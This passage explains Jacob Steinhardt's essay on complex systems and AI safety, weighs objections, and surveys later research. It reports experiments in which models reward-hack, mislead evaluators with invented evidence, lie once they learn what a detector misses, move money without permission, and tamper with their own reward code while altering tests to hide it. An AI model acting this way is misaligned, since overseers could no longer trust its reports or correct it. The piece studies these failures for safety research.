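# Jacob Steinhardt's essay "Complex Systems are Hard to Control"

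## What the essay argues and where it came from

"Complex Systems are Hard to Control" is a 2023 essay on AI safety by Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher and associate professor at the University of California, Berkeley. He was previously a research scientist at OpenAI, and since October 2024 he has also run Transluce, a nonprofit AI laboratory he co-founded, according to *Jacob Steinhardt*, a biography from the Singapore Conference on AI (SCAI). The essay appeared on his blog, Bounded Regret. It is also on the forum LessWrong, where it is dated 4 April 2023 in the list of posts under his account, jsteinhardt. That was three weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4.

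Steinhardt argues that the neural networks behind products like ChatGPT are complex systems, like ecosystems, financial markets and pathogens. People have long found such systems hard to control, so he concludes that the usual engineering methods will not be enough to make neural networks safe.

A neural network is a program made of many simple units, usually arranged in layers, and a "deep" network has many layers. Numerical weights set how strongly each unit affects the next. Developers set these weights through training rather than by hand. They feed the network examples, measure its error, and use an algorithm that repeatedly adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. A language model such as GPT-4 is trained in stages. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, it learns to predict text. Fine-tuning is later, smaller-scale training that adjusts the pretrained model's behavior,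 for instance so that it answers a question instead of continuing it with more questions.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a common way to fine-tune a model. People rate or compare the model's outputs, a second model usually learns to predict their judgments, and training then pushes the first model toward outputs that score well. The overseer is the person or system that judges the outputs.

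Alignment means getting an AI system to do what people intend, but training can reward only what the overseer can measure. Reward hacking means scoring well on the measured objective without doing what the developers wanted. For example, if raters prefer answers that sound certain, a model can earn high ratings by sounding certain when it is wrong.

### The argument

Steinhardt grants that engineering is a useful way of looking at all this. Building ChatGPT is an engineering job, after all, and it is natural to approach its safety by way of reliability, modularity, redundancy and the long tail of rare failures. His complaint is that this view misses part of the picture. He does not number his steps, but the argument comes to this:

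1. Complex adaptive systems either resist attempts to control them or respond to those attempts unpredictably.
2. Deep neural networks are complex adaptive systems.
3. So reliability, modularity and redundancy will not suffice to make deep neural networks safe.

A complex adaptive system is a system of many interacting parts that adapt to their environment and to one another over time. Steinhardt treats a neural network's weights and layers as its parts. His other examples are firms, financial markets, political parties, culture, traffic, pathogens, ecosystems, human brains, the climate and the Internet. Both premises are open to dispute. The conclusion also depends on the claim that the three engineering virtues are little help against the particular ways in which complex systems escape control. Neither premise contains this claim, and Steinhardt argues for it separately.

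Steinhardt's cases illustrate both halves of the first premise. One half is resistance, as when a city builds highways to relieve congestion, but the new capacity attracts new drivers and traffic ends up worse than before. The other is unpredictability, as when a park brings in a predator to reduce an invasive species, and the predator eats native species as well. This happens because the interactions among species are too dense for anyone to foresee every consequence, not because the system resists the change.

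Steinhardt attributes such outcomes to two features of complex systems. One is emergence, which means that the behavior of the whole cannot easily be reduced to the behavior of its parts. An investigator therefore cannot trace a failure to one faulty component, or predict how the system will behave as it evolves just by knowing its components. The other is feedback loops, in which a system's effects influence what it does next. Positive loops amplify change, whether or not the result is welcome. When Arctic ice melts, for example, it exposes darker water and land, which absorb more sunlight and cause more ice to melt. Other loops dampen change, so an intervention can have little effect.

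Steinhardt argues that four difficulties follow, including adaptivity and nonlinearity. An adaptive system changes in response to an intervention and so undoes some of its effect, as when a pathogen population evolves resistance to a new drug. In a nonlinear system, a small change in input can produce a large or surprising change in output. In Steinhardt's financial example, a central bank lowers interest rates to stimulate growth, investors take bigger risks, and a bubble forms that destabilizes the financial system when it bursts.

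Self-organization is the appearance of order without central control. The essay's example is human culture, which has no obvious place to intervene because nobody designed its structures. A government that campaigns for environmental conservation may meet resistance from workers whose jobs depend on fossil fuels, while fashion brands use the message to sell clothes. Self-organization leads to the last difficulty, redundancy. Several parts come to perform similar functions, so acting on one of them changes little. If a city redirects traffic away from one street, the traffic may move to nearby streets.

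### Why engineering falls short

Steinhardt argues that each engineering virtue fails for a different reason. A reliable method, for example, works consistently across the conditions it will face. Someone who wanted to influence a culture reliably might test messages on broad audiences and spread them through many channels. But new countercultures would probably form in response, and the message's ubiquity could provoke a backlash. Because the intervention itself changes the conditions, testing beforehand offers limited assurance.

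Modularity means dividing a system into parts with limited connections, so that engineers can understand each part separately and faults in one don't spread to the others. Steinhardt accepts that this could help, but he thinks it is almost impossible to achieve because interactions and feedback loops erode the divisions. His example is the separation of powers in the United States government. Over time, the branches have adapted to one another and found ways to assert power beyond their original scope. He cites the War Powers Resolution, a 1973 law on the president's use of armed force, and the commerce clause, the constitutional provision Congress has used to justify much of its regulation.

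Redundancy can make a system both more reliable and harder to control. An engineer adds a spare pump so that a plant keeps running when the first one breaks. In a complex adaptive system, nobody planned the redundant parts or knows where they all are. These parts keep the system running even when someone is trying to stop or change it, and they make it harder to analyze.

These arguments rest on examples, and the ones for reliability and modularity come from social systems. The examples make it plausible that the three virtues can help less than expected. How far this also holds inside a neural network depends on the second premise.

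### Goals that nobody set

Steinhardt identifies emergent goals as a difficulty characteristic of complex adaptive systems. An emergent goal is an outcome that a system persistently pushes toward even though no designer or single part set it. Ant colonies, for example, find food, build nests and protect themselves, while each ant follows simple rules. The word "goal" here does not imply a mind or a plan. Steinhardt observes that for parts of the COVID-19 pandemic, society behaved as if it had the goal of keeping the reproduction number R close to 1, although nobody wanted R to be 1. R is the average number of people each infected person infects, so an epidemic grows when R is above 1 and shrinks when it is below. People grew less careful when cases fell and more careful when they rose, and many policies had surprisingly little effect.

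A system's official purpose and its members' wishes are not reliable guides to what it will do. An organization's stated principles rarely match the goals it pursues in practice, because the people inside it compete with each other. Steinhardt gives the example of "launch, promote, abandon", in which managers pursue what will get them promoted at the organization's expense. Outcomes can also differ from individual motives, since groups of well-meaning people often do harm and self-interested people often create valuable products. Groups also drift into consensus even when most members would prefer more variety of opinion.

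Self-preservation and growth recur as goals in very different systems. Evolution explains them in biology, but Steinhardt also finds them in bureaucracies and companies, and he concludes that complex systems need constant checks to keep them from encroaching on other domains. He adds that many emergent goals center on acquiring power or resources. Emergent goals are where the comparison matters most for AI, because a powerful model with such a goal would push in a direction its developers had not chosen, and they could not remove the goal just by restating the official objective or repairing a component.

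### The six pieces of advice

From the comparison Steinhardt draws six recommendations for deep learning:

1. Build sharp cliffs, his term for incentives under which every small step toward bad behavior is clearly punished, and avoid gradual slopes that lead toward it.
2. Consider not building certain systems at all.
3. Keep AI systems diverse, since diverse systems are more resilient.
4. Avoid positive feedback loops, above all those that could rapidly improve a model's capabilities or shift its goals.
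5. Grow large safe systems out of small safe ones, which means making a model safe throughout pretraining instead of counting on fine-tuning to repair it.
6. Train models to have limited aims, so that they stop pursuing a goal after a certain point.

Steinhardt credits the last idea to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic. He thinks diversity and controlling feedback loops are familiar to engineers but not yet widely used in machine learning, and that the other four ideas are uncommon even in traditional engineering.

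### Where the ideas came from

Steinhardt explains emergence with the phrase "More is Different", the title of a paper by the physicist Philip Anderson. Anderson (1972) accepted that the same fundamental laws govern all ordinary matter, but denied that anyone could therefore start from the laws and work out the rest. For example, an ammonia molecule is a small pyramid with nitrogen at the tip. It turns itself inside out about 30 billion times a second, so over time it favors neither orientation. Hydrogen phosphide, which is twice as heavy, flips at a tenth of that rate, and a sugar molecule of about 40 atoms never flips. All three molecules follow the same laws, but the sugar molecule no longer shows the symmetry of those laws. Physicists had every fundamental law needed to explain superconductivity for 30 years before they explained it.

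Anderson was more cautious than some who have borrowed the slogan. He wrote that there might be "no useful parallel" between complexity in simple physical cases and in cultural or biological ones, except that it is generally far easier to analyze a whole into its parts than to understand the whole from them. That exception is roughly what Steinhardt needs for his definition of emergence, but it doesn't support the further idea that markets, ecosystems and networks pose the same control problems.

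Steinhardt had already applied the slogan "more is different" to AI in a series of posts from January 2022. The introduction, *More Is Different for AI*, contrasts two approaches to AI safety. The engineering approach starts from existing systems and their observed faults, while the approach he calls "Philosophy" reasons about the limit of very advanced systems, often through thought experiments. He started on the engineering side but came to think that most of his colleagues underrated the Philosophy approach.

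He gives his main reason in *Future ML Systems Will Be Qualitatively Different*, of 11 January 2022, which defines "emergence" as a qualitative change that results from an increase in scale. One of his examples is "grokking", a kind of delayed learning. On certain artificial mathematics problems, networks answered every training example correctly after 1,000 steps but almost none of the unfamiliar ones. Their accuracy on unfamiliar problems suddenly rose after around 100,000 steps and was near perfect by a million. Steinhardt dated four qualitative shifts in the field to about 1995, about 2015, 2020 and 2021, though he conceded that the list probably suffered from selection bias. He argued that extrapolating trends defeats itself when one of the trends is that trends break more and more often. By 2023 he defined emergence by how a whole relates to its parts, rather than by what happens as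 a system grows. The two ideas overlap, but a system can have either kind of emergence without the other.

Steinhardt's interest in complex systems themselves appeared a week later in *Thought experiments provide a third anchor*, which discussed which comparisons, or "anchors", people should use to predict future AI. He wrote that he was "most excited about better understanding complex systems" (Steinhardt, 2022). In a follow-up, *Anchor Weights for ML*, he gave current machine learning a rough weight of 4, complex systems 3, thought experiments 2, evolution 0.5 and humans 0.3. He thought most people overlooked complex systems, and the weight he gave them was his biggest disagreement with others, apart from his case for balancing current systems against thought experiments.

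A less academic source is John Gall, an American pediatrician who in 1975 published *General Systemantics*, on how systems work and especially how they fail. Gall first published it himself, after thirty publishers had rejected it. Steinhardt cites its claims that systems encroach, that they develop goals of their own, and that large working systems grow out of small working ones. Steinhardt's fifth piece of advice is the last of these claims, with "safe" in place of "working". Gall argued from experience and anecdote, so his claims are maxims rather than measured regularities.

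Steinhardt says he owes a significant debt to Dan Hendrycks, who championed the complex systems view early on as a doctoral student in his lab and now directs the Center for AI Safety. In a 2022 post on complex systems and AI safety, Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside counted deep learning models among complex systems, along with power grids and social insects, and warned against explaining such systems by taking them apart. Many of the post's lessons came from Gall, so Steinhardt may well have come to Gall's book this way. Much of the post, however, treated the AI research community as a complex system too and discussed how to improve its safety culture. Steinhardt's essay is narrower and mostly about the models. The idea has since entered teaching. *Complex Systems* (Hendrycks, 2024), a chapter of a textbook on AI safety, covers the side effects of intervening in complex systems and recommends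 Gall as reading.

According to the statement of authorship at the end of the essay, Steinhardt came up with the idea and the structure, and GPT-4 produced the examples of complex systems and the reasons why they are hard to control. Steinhardt worked with GPT-4 on the lessons for deep learning, wrote the other sections himself, and edited and sometimes expanded GPT-4's text. So the highways, the predator and the interest rates are examples GPT-4 produced to illustrate a thesis it was given. They explain the first premise well enough, but they are not a sample of cases collected to test it.

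Steinhardt wrote in April 2023 that resistance to change and emergent goals, which he ranked among the thorniest problems of complex adaptive systems, were "not yet commonplace" in deep networks. He saw an early sign in Sydney, the persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which had tried to convince one user that the year was 2022 and to get a journalist to leave his wife. He expected both problems to arise in the future and wanted developers to start on countermeasures immediately. He did not say when he expected them to arise or how often they would have to occur to count as commonplace.

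## Whether complex systems resist control and neural networks are among them

Control can mean predicting what a system will do, steering it to a chosen target, or limiting the harm it does. Steinhardt's first premise mostly concerns prediction and steering. Safety depends more on limiting harm, which people can sometimes do even with systems they can't predict or steer.

### Roads and tolls

Traffic is a good test of the premise because economists have measured it closely. Duranton and Turner (2011), in *The Fundamental Law of Road Congestion*, studied 228 American metropolitan areas with data from 1983, 1993 and 2003. Simply comparing cities could mislead, since governments may build roads where they expect traffic to grow. Duranton and Turner therefore used a 1947 plan for the interstate highways, a map of railroads from about 1898, and the routes of explorers between 1835 and 1850 to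 identify differences in road supply that recent demand was unlikely to have caused. By their best estimate, 10% more interstate highway leads to 10.3% more driving on the interstates.

Steinhardt writes that new highways leave congestion worse than before. Duranton and Turner's estimate supports a weaker claim, that traffic grows roughly in proportion to the amount of road, so congestion returns to about its previous level. Adding a road can sometimes reduce how much traffic a network carries (the Braess paradox), but Duranton and Turner call such cases pathological and set them aside. Their result also shows that a system can be predictable and still be hard to control. New roads fail to relieve congestion so regularly that the economist Anthony Downs proposed a law to that effect in 1962.

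Duranton and Turner concluded that charging drivers was the main remaining tool. On 5 January 2025, New York introduced a daytime toll of $9 for cars entering most of Manhattan south of 60th Street. In *The Network-Wide Effects of Congestion Pricing*, Cook, Kreidieh and colleagues (2026) used Google Maps data and the experience of other large American cities to estimate that traffic in the zone moved 11% faster than it would have without the toll. The gain was 15% in the first four months and 10% after that, probably because some drivers came back once they learned that the roads were faster. Drivers adapted, as Steinhardt would expect, but they undid only about a third of the effect. Unlike a new road, which loses its appeal once it fills up, a toll keeps making each trip more expensive.

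Simple before-and-after figures are less favourable to the toll. In the first year, 11% fewer vehicles entered the zone and weekday speeds rose 4%, according to *ICYMI* (2026), a press release from the MTA, the transport authority that runs the toll. In *Congestion Pricing, One Year In*, Charles Komanoff, who supports the toll, calculated from taxi and Uber records that speeds were barely higher than a year earlier. Speeds had been falling by about 5% a year, so even no change was an improvement on the trend. By the autumn of 2026, the measures conflicted. SparkyData's *Twenty months of the toll* (2026) reported that weekday entries were still falling, but the city's yellow-taxi indicator had dropped to 6.5 miles per hour, its lowest on record.

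The toll has probably made traffic faster than it would have been, but nobody can use it to hold traffic at a chosen speed. One intervention failed in a predictable way and another partly worked, so the first premise is too strong as a general statement.

### Objections to the first premise

A reader on LessWrong objected that the essay's thesis is partly circular. People tend to call a system complex when they find it hard to understand, and a system they don't understand will be hard to control. Steinhardt's definition avoids most of this circularity because it refers to parts that interact and adapt, not to how hard they are to understand. Some of it remains in his definition of emergence, which depends on what people can *easily* reduce to the parts.

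The same reader pointed out that most of the examples are single attempts. In one, a city builds a highway that fails to relieve congestion, and the example stops there. In practice people can learn from the failure and try something else, as New York did. The reader also objected to the example of the United States government. Steinhardt observes that the branches found ways around the separation of powers, but he doesn't ask how the government would have behaved without it. He needs that comparison because an imperfect barrier can still prevent a great deal of harm.

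Jason Crawford goes further in *How to tame a complex system*, on his blog The Roots of Progress. He accepts that nature is a complex system that people can't fully predict or control, but argues that this doesn't matter much. People still can't control the weather, but they irrigate crops, heat buildings and evacuate cities before hurricanes. Infectious disease is harder because pathogens evolve, but almost all pathogens spread by a few routes, such as food, water, air and insect bites, and almost all die when exposed to enough heat or bleach. People used these regularities to cut deaths from infection by orders of magnitude without predicting the course of each epidemic.

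Crawford is right that limiting harm doesn't require full prediction, but the successes he cites depended on people being able to try many times and learn from failures that, though often deadly, left others alive. They also depended on what he calls "known variability". For example, an engineer can't predict the next flood, but can estimate the height of the worst flood in a century and build the levee higher.

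AI meets the first of these conditions for ordinary faults, which developers can observe in large numbers and correct. It might not meet it for the worst failures, if a powerful system did irreversible damage. The condition of known variability is also hard to meet, because a new model may have abilities that its predecessors lacked. And a capable AI system might look for gaps in its safeguards, which a flood does not do with a levee. Disease is a closer comparison because it adapts to people's defenses. People have made progress against it for about 150 years but have not eliminated it.

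### Redundancy and emergence in networks

The second premise, that deep neural networks are complex adaptive systems, requires their parts to adapt to their surroundings and to one another. The parts do this during training, when the best value for one weight depends on the others. They mostly stop adapting after release because developers usually leave the weights fixed, but the users, companies and other programs around the network keep adapting.

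As evidence of redundancy, Steinhardt cites a paper he co-authored, *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022). The paper investigates how GPT-2 small, an early language model, predicts which name should end a sentence. If Mary and John have gone to a store and John then gives a drink to someone, the sentence should end with "Mary". The model has 144 attention heads, components that move information between places in a text. The researchers identified three, the "name movers", that copy the right name to the output.

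They then disabled all three at once, replacing the heads' outputs with an average from similar sentences about other people. The gap between the model's scores for the right and wrong names shrank by only 5% because other heads compensated. The researchers called the eight most influential of these "backup name movers". Their full explanation involved 26 heads. It seemed complete when they removed heads at random or by type, but when they searched for the most revealing combinations to remove, their reconstruction and the real model differed by up to 87% of the original gap.

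This is good evidence that redundancy makes a network hard to analyze. It is weaker evidence that networks adapt to interference, because the weights never changed and the backup heads already existed. Wang and colleagues suspected that the redundancy came from dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of the network so that it does not depend too much on any of them. If so, the developers partly caused the redundancy themselves. But in *The Hydra Effect* (2023), Thomas McGrath and colleagues reported similar compensation in models trained without dropout.

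Steinhardt's example of emergence is new behavior that appears as networks grow. Jason Wei and colleagues, in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. They collected many tasks on which performance stayed near chance and then rose sharply with size. Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the choice of metric can produce such jumps. Suppose an answer has five digits and a model gets each one right independently with probability *p*, so it gets the whole answer right with probability *p*⁵. If *p* rises steadily from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, the share of fully correct answers goes from 3% to 17% to 59%, which looks like a sudden leap.

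When Schaeffer and his co-authors gave GPT-3 models partial credit in arithmetic, the improvement became smooth. They also found that over 92% of the apparent emergent abilities in BIG-bench, a large collection of tests, occurred under two metrics, neither of which gave partial credit. This weakens the case that abilities appear suddenly, but it doesn't make them easy to predict. Someone still has to know which smooth measure to watch, and sometimes an all-or-nothing measure is the one that matters, as when a lock opens only if all five digits of a code are correct.

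In *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025), David Krakauer, John Krakauer and Melanie Mitchell argued that, in complexity science, a system shows emergence when a few higher-level quantities can stand in for its detailed workings, as temperature and pressure stand in for the motions of the molecules in a gas. A jump in a test score is not enough to show this. Emergence of this kind could even make a network easier to control, by giving people a simpler description to work with.

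Steinhardt also gives evidence that doesn't depend on jumps. Researchers noticed some important behaviors of language models only when they ran large automated tests in 2022. For example, the models agreed with whatever views a user expressed and gave less accurate answers to users who said they had little education. Nobody had set out to produce these behaviors, and developers couldn't correct them before noticing them.

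### Goals without agents

Steinhardt argues that groups of neurons in a network could form something like an agent, at a level between the single neuron and the whole network. He is answering the objection that networks are less likely to develop emergent goals because a neuron only does a small calculation, whereas firms, animals and people pursue goals of their own. He compares such a group to obsessive-compulsive disorder, in which a person feels driven to do something, such as cleaning, and finds reasons not to stop. He interprets the disorder as a part of the brain with its own aim and means of preserving itself. If he is right, simple units can support something like an agent, but the analogy gives no reason to think that training produces one in artificial networks.

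In October 2023 Steinhardt restated the idea in terms of "unwanted drives", which made it easier to test. A drive is a coherent pattern of behavior that pushes a system or its surroundings toward some outcome, and it is unwanted if nobody built it in and it does harm. This definition does not require the network to contain agents. For example, a chatbot has an unwanted drive if it insists on a false claim and tries to persuade a doubtful user, but not if it merely gets a fact wrong.

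Steinhardt described two ways unwanted drives can arise. One is reward hacking. In one experiment, a network trained to maximize traffic speed on a highway blocked the on-ramps, which sped up the highway but made traffic worse overall. The other is that a skill learned for one purpose carries over into situations where it isn't useful, as when a well-fed cat still hunts birds.

He also thought most drives would limit themselves, since a drive that took over a model's behavior would lower its performance in varied training. He worried about exceptions, such as drives that are useful almost everywhere and drives that activate so rarely that training never corrects them. Fine-tuning on a narrow task could also remove a limit that earlier training had set.

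Later experiments have shown that narrow fine-tuning can have broad effects. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing insecure code without telling the user it was insecure. The resulting model also behaved badly on subjects unrelated to code, for instance by sometimes saying that AI should enslave humans. It gave misaligned answers to a selected set of questions about 20% of the time, while the original model gave none. The effect disappeared when the researchers changed the examples so that users asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The code was the same, so the model must have learned from the apparent intent behind it.

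Other researchers soon produced the same effect with bad medical advice, and in much smaller models. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI traced it largely to an internal pattern associated with morally questionable characters. They also restored good behavior by fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples.

Emergent misalignment supports Steinhardt's view that a small intervention can have large effects that nobody intended. It is weaker evidence for emergent goals. Most of the bad behavior consisted of answers to single questions, which don't necessarily show that a model persistently pursues an outcome. The OpenAI researchers also found the misalignment fairly easy to reverse.

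### Feedback around a deployed model

Even a network with fixed weights can be part of a feedback loop, in which its output changes something in the world and the result comes back as new input. *Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking* (Pan, Jones and colleagues, 2024), which Steinhardt also co-authored, studies the effects of such loops. In-context reward hacking occurs when a deployed model, without any further training, pursues an objective in a way that causes harmful side effects.

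The researchers identified two ways this happens. In output-refinement, the model keeps improving the same piece of work. They had models write tweets, compare them with earlier ones and try to make them more engaging. Over repeated rounds, the tweets became more engaging but also more toxic. In policy-refinement, the model changes its whole approach after meeting an obstacle. For example, an agent that can't pay a bill because the account has too little money might move money from another account without permission.

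Testing a model only once on each question will miss such behavior, because the harm builds up over several rounds. Pan and colleagues therefore recommended testing models over more rounds, with more kinds of feedback loop and with unusual events added. Their experiments make the best case for the second premise, since the combined system of model and surroundings adapts even though the network does not. But they built the simulated loops themselves, so the results show that the process can happen but not how often it does in ordinary use.

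### What developers can do to a network

The most important difference between neural networks and Steinhardt's other complex systems is the access developers have to a network. They can copy it, run it again on the same input, change one component and see what happens, or restore an earlier version, whereas an economy has no backup to restore. The experiments on GPT-2 depended on this kind of access.

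Nora Belrose took a more hopeful view of feedback in "AI Pause Will Likely Backfire", which Steinhardt published as a guest post on his blog in October 2023. She argued that alignment researchers make progress by trying methods on real models and learning from the results, so a pause in development would deprive them of the feedback they need. She meant feedback to the people correcting a system, whereas Steinhardt worries about feedback within the system itself. Later that year, Belrose and Quintin Pope explicitly compared neural networks with living things in *AI is easy to control*. They wrote that parents and animal trainers can influence a brain only from outside, whereas developers can see every weight in a network and use training to adjust all of them directly.

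This access is an advantage, but it covers only the network. Nobody can rerun the users, markets and websites around it. Once developers publish a model's weights, they can't retrain the copies on other people's computers. Being able to read billions of weights is also of limited use to someone who doesn't know what they do.

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott doubted that anyone would come to understand neural networks by studying them piece by piece. They argued that years of such work had produced little. They thought this was to be expected, because complex systems rarely reduce to explanations short enough for a person to grasp. They recommended starting from large patterns of activity that correspond to whole concepts.

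Findings in late 2026 made individual neurons look far more understandable. Many researchers had believed that single neurons mix unrelated concepts, and a project that Nick Cammarata started at OpenAI in 2023 could interpret only about 1.7% of them. Cammarata, now at Goodfire, estimates in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that when positive and negative activity are counted separately, about 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job and another 7% or so have two related jobs. Cammarata warns that the figures depend on what counts as one job and on how much weight to give weak activity. Anthropic researchers similarly found, in Part 1 of *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability* (November 2026), that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once.

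These results count against Hendrycks and Hiscott's pessimism about components, but they do not show that networks are modular, because modules must also have limited connections to one another. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), by Cammarata's colleagues Tigges, Kowal and others, argues that only a few neurons matter at any moment. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) checked this in 23 open models by counting how many neurons each one needs to keep its predictions almost unchanged. Larger models need a smaller share of their neurons but a greater number. The largest model in Google's Gemma 3 family needs about twenty times as many neurons per word or word fragment as the smallest. An investigator may therefore understand every neuron in a large model and still struggle to work out what thousands of them do together. Anderson considered this step from parts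 to whole the hard one.

Understandable neurons already have some practical use, however. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used them to steer models about as well as trained methods do and to help an auditor find hidden behavior in fine-tuned models. They also examined "unlearning", in which developers train a model to forget hazardous knowledge, in this case about cyberattacks. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. Steinhardt's comparison would lead one to expect this kind of failure, and the researchers could detect it because they could look inside the network.

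## What the essay advises for training models

Three of Steinhardt's six recommendations are about training models: build sharp cliffs, grow large safe systems out of small safe ones, and give models limited aims. He argues for them mainly by comparison with antibiotics, Gall's working systems and bank regulation.

### Sharp cliffs

Steinhardt thinks developers should train models under strong oversight from the start, rather than begin with error-prone human evaluators and bring in better ones gradually. With the gradual approach, a model could learn to fool the early evaluators, and each small improvement in oversight would then reward a small improvement in deception. If oversight starts out strong, a successful deception has to be very different from anything the model already does. Training mostly reinforces behavior that a model already tries, so the model might never find one. Steinhardt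 compares this to prescribing enough of an antibiotic to kill all the bacteria by a wide margin, because bacteria that survive a smaller dose can evolve resistance.

Steinhardt had put numbers on the incentive two months earlier, in February 2023. He counted as deception anything that misleads the overseer and scores at least as well as doing the task, whatever the model intends. Suppose an overseer rates answers from 1 to 7. A typical good answer gets 6, a deceptive answer gets 6.5 if the overseer misses it, and it gets 1 if the overseer catches it. If the overseer misses it with probability *p*, deception pays when

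6.5*p* + (1 − *p*) > 6, that is, when *p* > 10/11, or about 91%.

Deceiving earns an average reward of 6.225 when the overseer misses 95% of deceptions, so training slightly favors it. The average falls to 3.75 when the overseer misses half of them.

The threshold depends on both the scores and the overseer's skill. If a caught deception still scored 5, deceiving would be the better strategy once *p* passed 67%. If instead the task were so hard that an honest attempt scored only 3, deceiving would be better from about 36%. A cliff therefore requires a heavy penalty and tasks on which the model can do well honestly.

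The same arithmetic implies that deception could appear suddenly. A model that could get away with deception 90% of the time would have no reason to try it, but at 92% it would have reason to try it always. Developers might therefore see almost no deception until the model was already good at it. Steinhardt expected a less abrupt change in practice, because some questions are easier to deceive people about than others, but he still thought deception could increase quickly. A cliff also removes the warning that a gradual slope provides, when models make clumsy early attempts that people can notice. Steinhardt described the sudden onset in February and recommended cliffs in April, but the April essay does not discuss how the two fit together.

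### Do high doses prevent resistance?

Biologists dispute the medical rule that Steinhardt borrows. Read, Day and Huijben (2011) argued in *The Evolution of Drug Resistance and the Curious Orthodoxy of Aggressive Chemotherapy* that the harshest treatment gives the greatest advantage to any resistant pathogens already in the patient. Most malaria patients carry several strains, which compete for resources such as red blood cells. Resistant strains tend to be weaker competitors, so the ordinary strains keep their numbers low. An aggressive course of drugs kills the ordinary strains and lets the resistant ones multiply without that competition.

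*Does High-Dose Antimicrobial Chemotherapy Prevent the Evolution of Resistance?* (Day and Read, 2016) turns this into a mathematical model. In their model, the probability that resistance emerges is approximately 1 − e^(−*H*), where the hazard *H* has one part from resistant mutants that arise during treatment and another from resistant pathogens present at the start. A higher dose leaves fewer ordinary pathogens to mutate, but it also removes the competition that keeps resistant ones rare. The hazard is greatest at some intermediate dose, so the best choice is either the highest dose a patient can tolerate or the lowest that works, depending on the drug and the disease. Day and Read found no support for "hit hard" as a general rule.

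Aggressive treatment does work when a tolerable dose suppresses even the resistant strain, as combination therapy for HIV does in patients who take it reliably. But Huijben, Bell and colleagues (2013) found in *Aggressive Chemotherapy and the Selection of Drug Resistant Pathogens* that in mice with malaria, milder treatment made onward transmission of resistance more than 150 times less likely, without worsening the animals' health. There is little evidence from outside the laboratory. Huijben, Boampong and colleagues (2026) note in *Lessons from oncology* that researchers have rarely compared strategies for managing resistance in public health or farming, where trials are expensive and hard to replicate.

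So Steinhardt has good reason to warn against half measures, but not to claim that more force is always safer, if that is what he means. The corrected biology suggests that strong oversight of an AI model should work if it catches even the best deception the model can already produce. If the model starts out with some deceptions that the overseer can't detect, training will remove the detectable ones and leave the others. The parallel is imperfect because honest answers also compete to replace the deceptions that training removes, and an infection has no equivalent of honest answers. Where honest answers score well, they may replace most of those deceptions.

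### What happens under weak oversight

Steinhardt later co-authored an experiment on what models learn from fallible evaluators. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models with RLHF to answer questions about long passages and to write programs, then paid people to judge the results. The evaluators had three minutes for each answer and ten for each program, and earned more for correct judgments.

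RLHF raised people's approval rate for outputs by 6 to 14 percentage points, but it barely changed how many outputs were correct. Evaluators were also fooled more often. In one question-answering setup, they accepted 41.0% of wrong answers before RLHF and 65.1% after. The trained models supported wrong answers with invented evidence that people found convincing. They also wrote tangled programs that passed the evaluators' own tests. One program passed every test its evaluator wrote, but only about a quarter of the full set.

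When Wen and colleagues trained models on an accurate reward instead, the models gave more correct answers and misled people far less often when their answers were wrong. This result supports strong oversight in general but doesn't test Steinhardt's claim about sequence, because they did not compare evaluators of different ability or replace weak evaluators with strong ones partway through training.

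Experiments with lie detectors show that training can raise Steinhardt's *p*, an effect the 91% calculation doesn't account for. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, used a detector to help label training data. An undetected lie scored 2, the truth 1 and a detected lie −1, so a model that lied at random would gain only if the detector caught fewer than a third of its lies. But with one common training method, models lied more than 85% of the time when the detector caught fewer than about three quarters of lies, because they had learned which ones it missed. The same method produced honest models when the detector was accurate enough.

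Carson Denison and colleagues came closer to testing a gradual slope in *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024). They trained a model on a series of tasks with flawed rewards that offered steadily more serious ways to cheat. Early on, the model could score well by agreeing with a user's politics. Later, it could alter a checklist to make unfinished work look complete. In a final task, which was not part of the training, it had access to the code that calculated its own reward. It tampered with that code in 45 of 32,768 attempts, and in seven of those it also changed the tests to hide what it had done. A model that had not been trained on the series never tampered with the code in 100,000 attempts. The rate is tiny, but small kinds of cheating did lead to a larger kind that nobody had trained. However, the experiment varied the seriousness of the cheating and kept the quality of the overseer the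 same.

The order of training problems also matters. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) studied small models learning to solve programming problems in settings with a known loophole. They tried to predict when reward hacking would take over, defined as the first step at which at least half of a model's attempts exploited the loophole. They built a simulator from a few training runs and used it to choose promising orders for the same problems. In real training, those orders delayed the takeover by 96.6% on average compared with ordinary ones. Starting with the easy problems, a common practice, led to an earlier takeover than many alternatives. Deng and colleagues suggest this is because it leaves the hard problems until late, when few honest solutions succeed and can compete with cheating. That fits the arithmetic above, in which deception becomes worthwhile sooner when honest work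 scores badly.

All these experiments measure whether a model deceives or cheats. But a model can also behave well because it expects a grader to reward good behavior, in which case a cliff has taught it something narrower than honesty. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, using versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. They fine-tuned one copy of each version on invented documents in which the grader rewarded finishing the task by any means while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and a second copy on documents in which these preferences were swapped. They then gave both copies a coding task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

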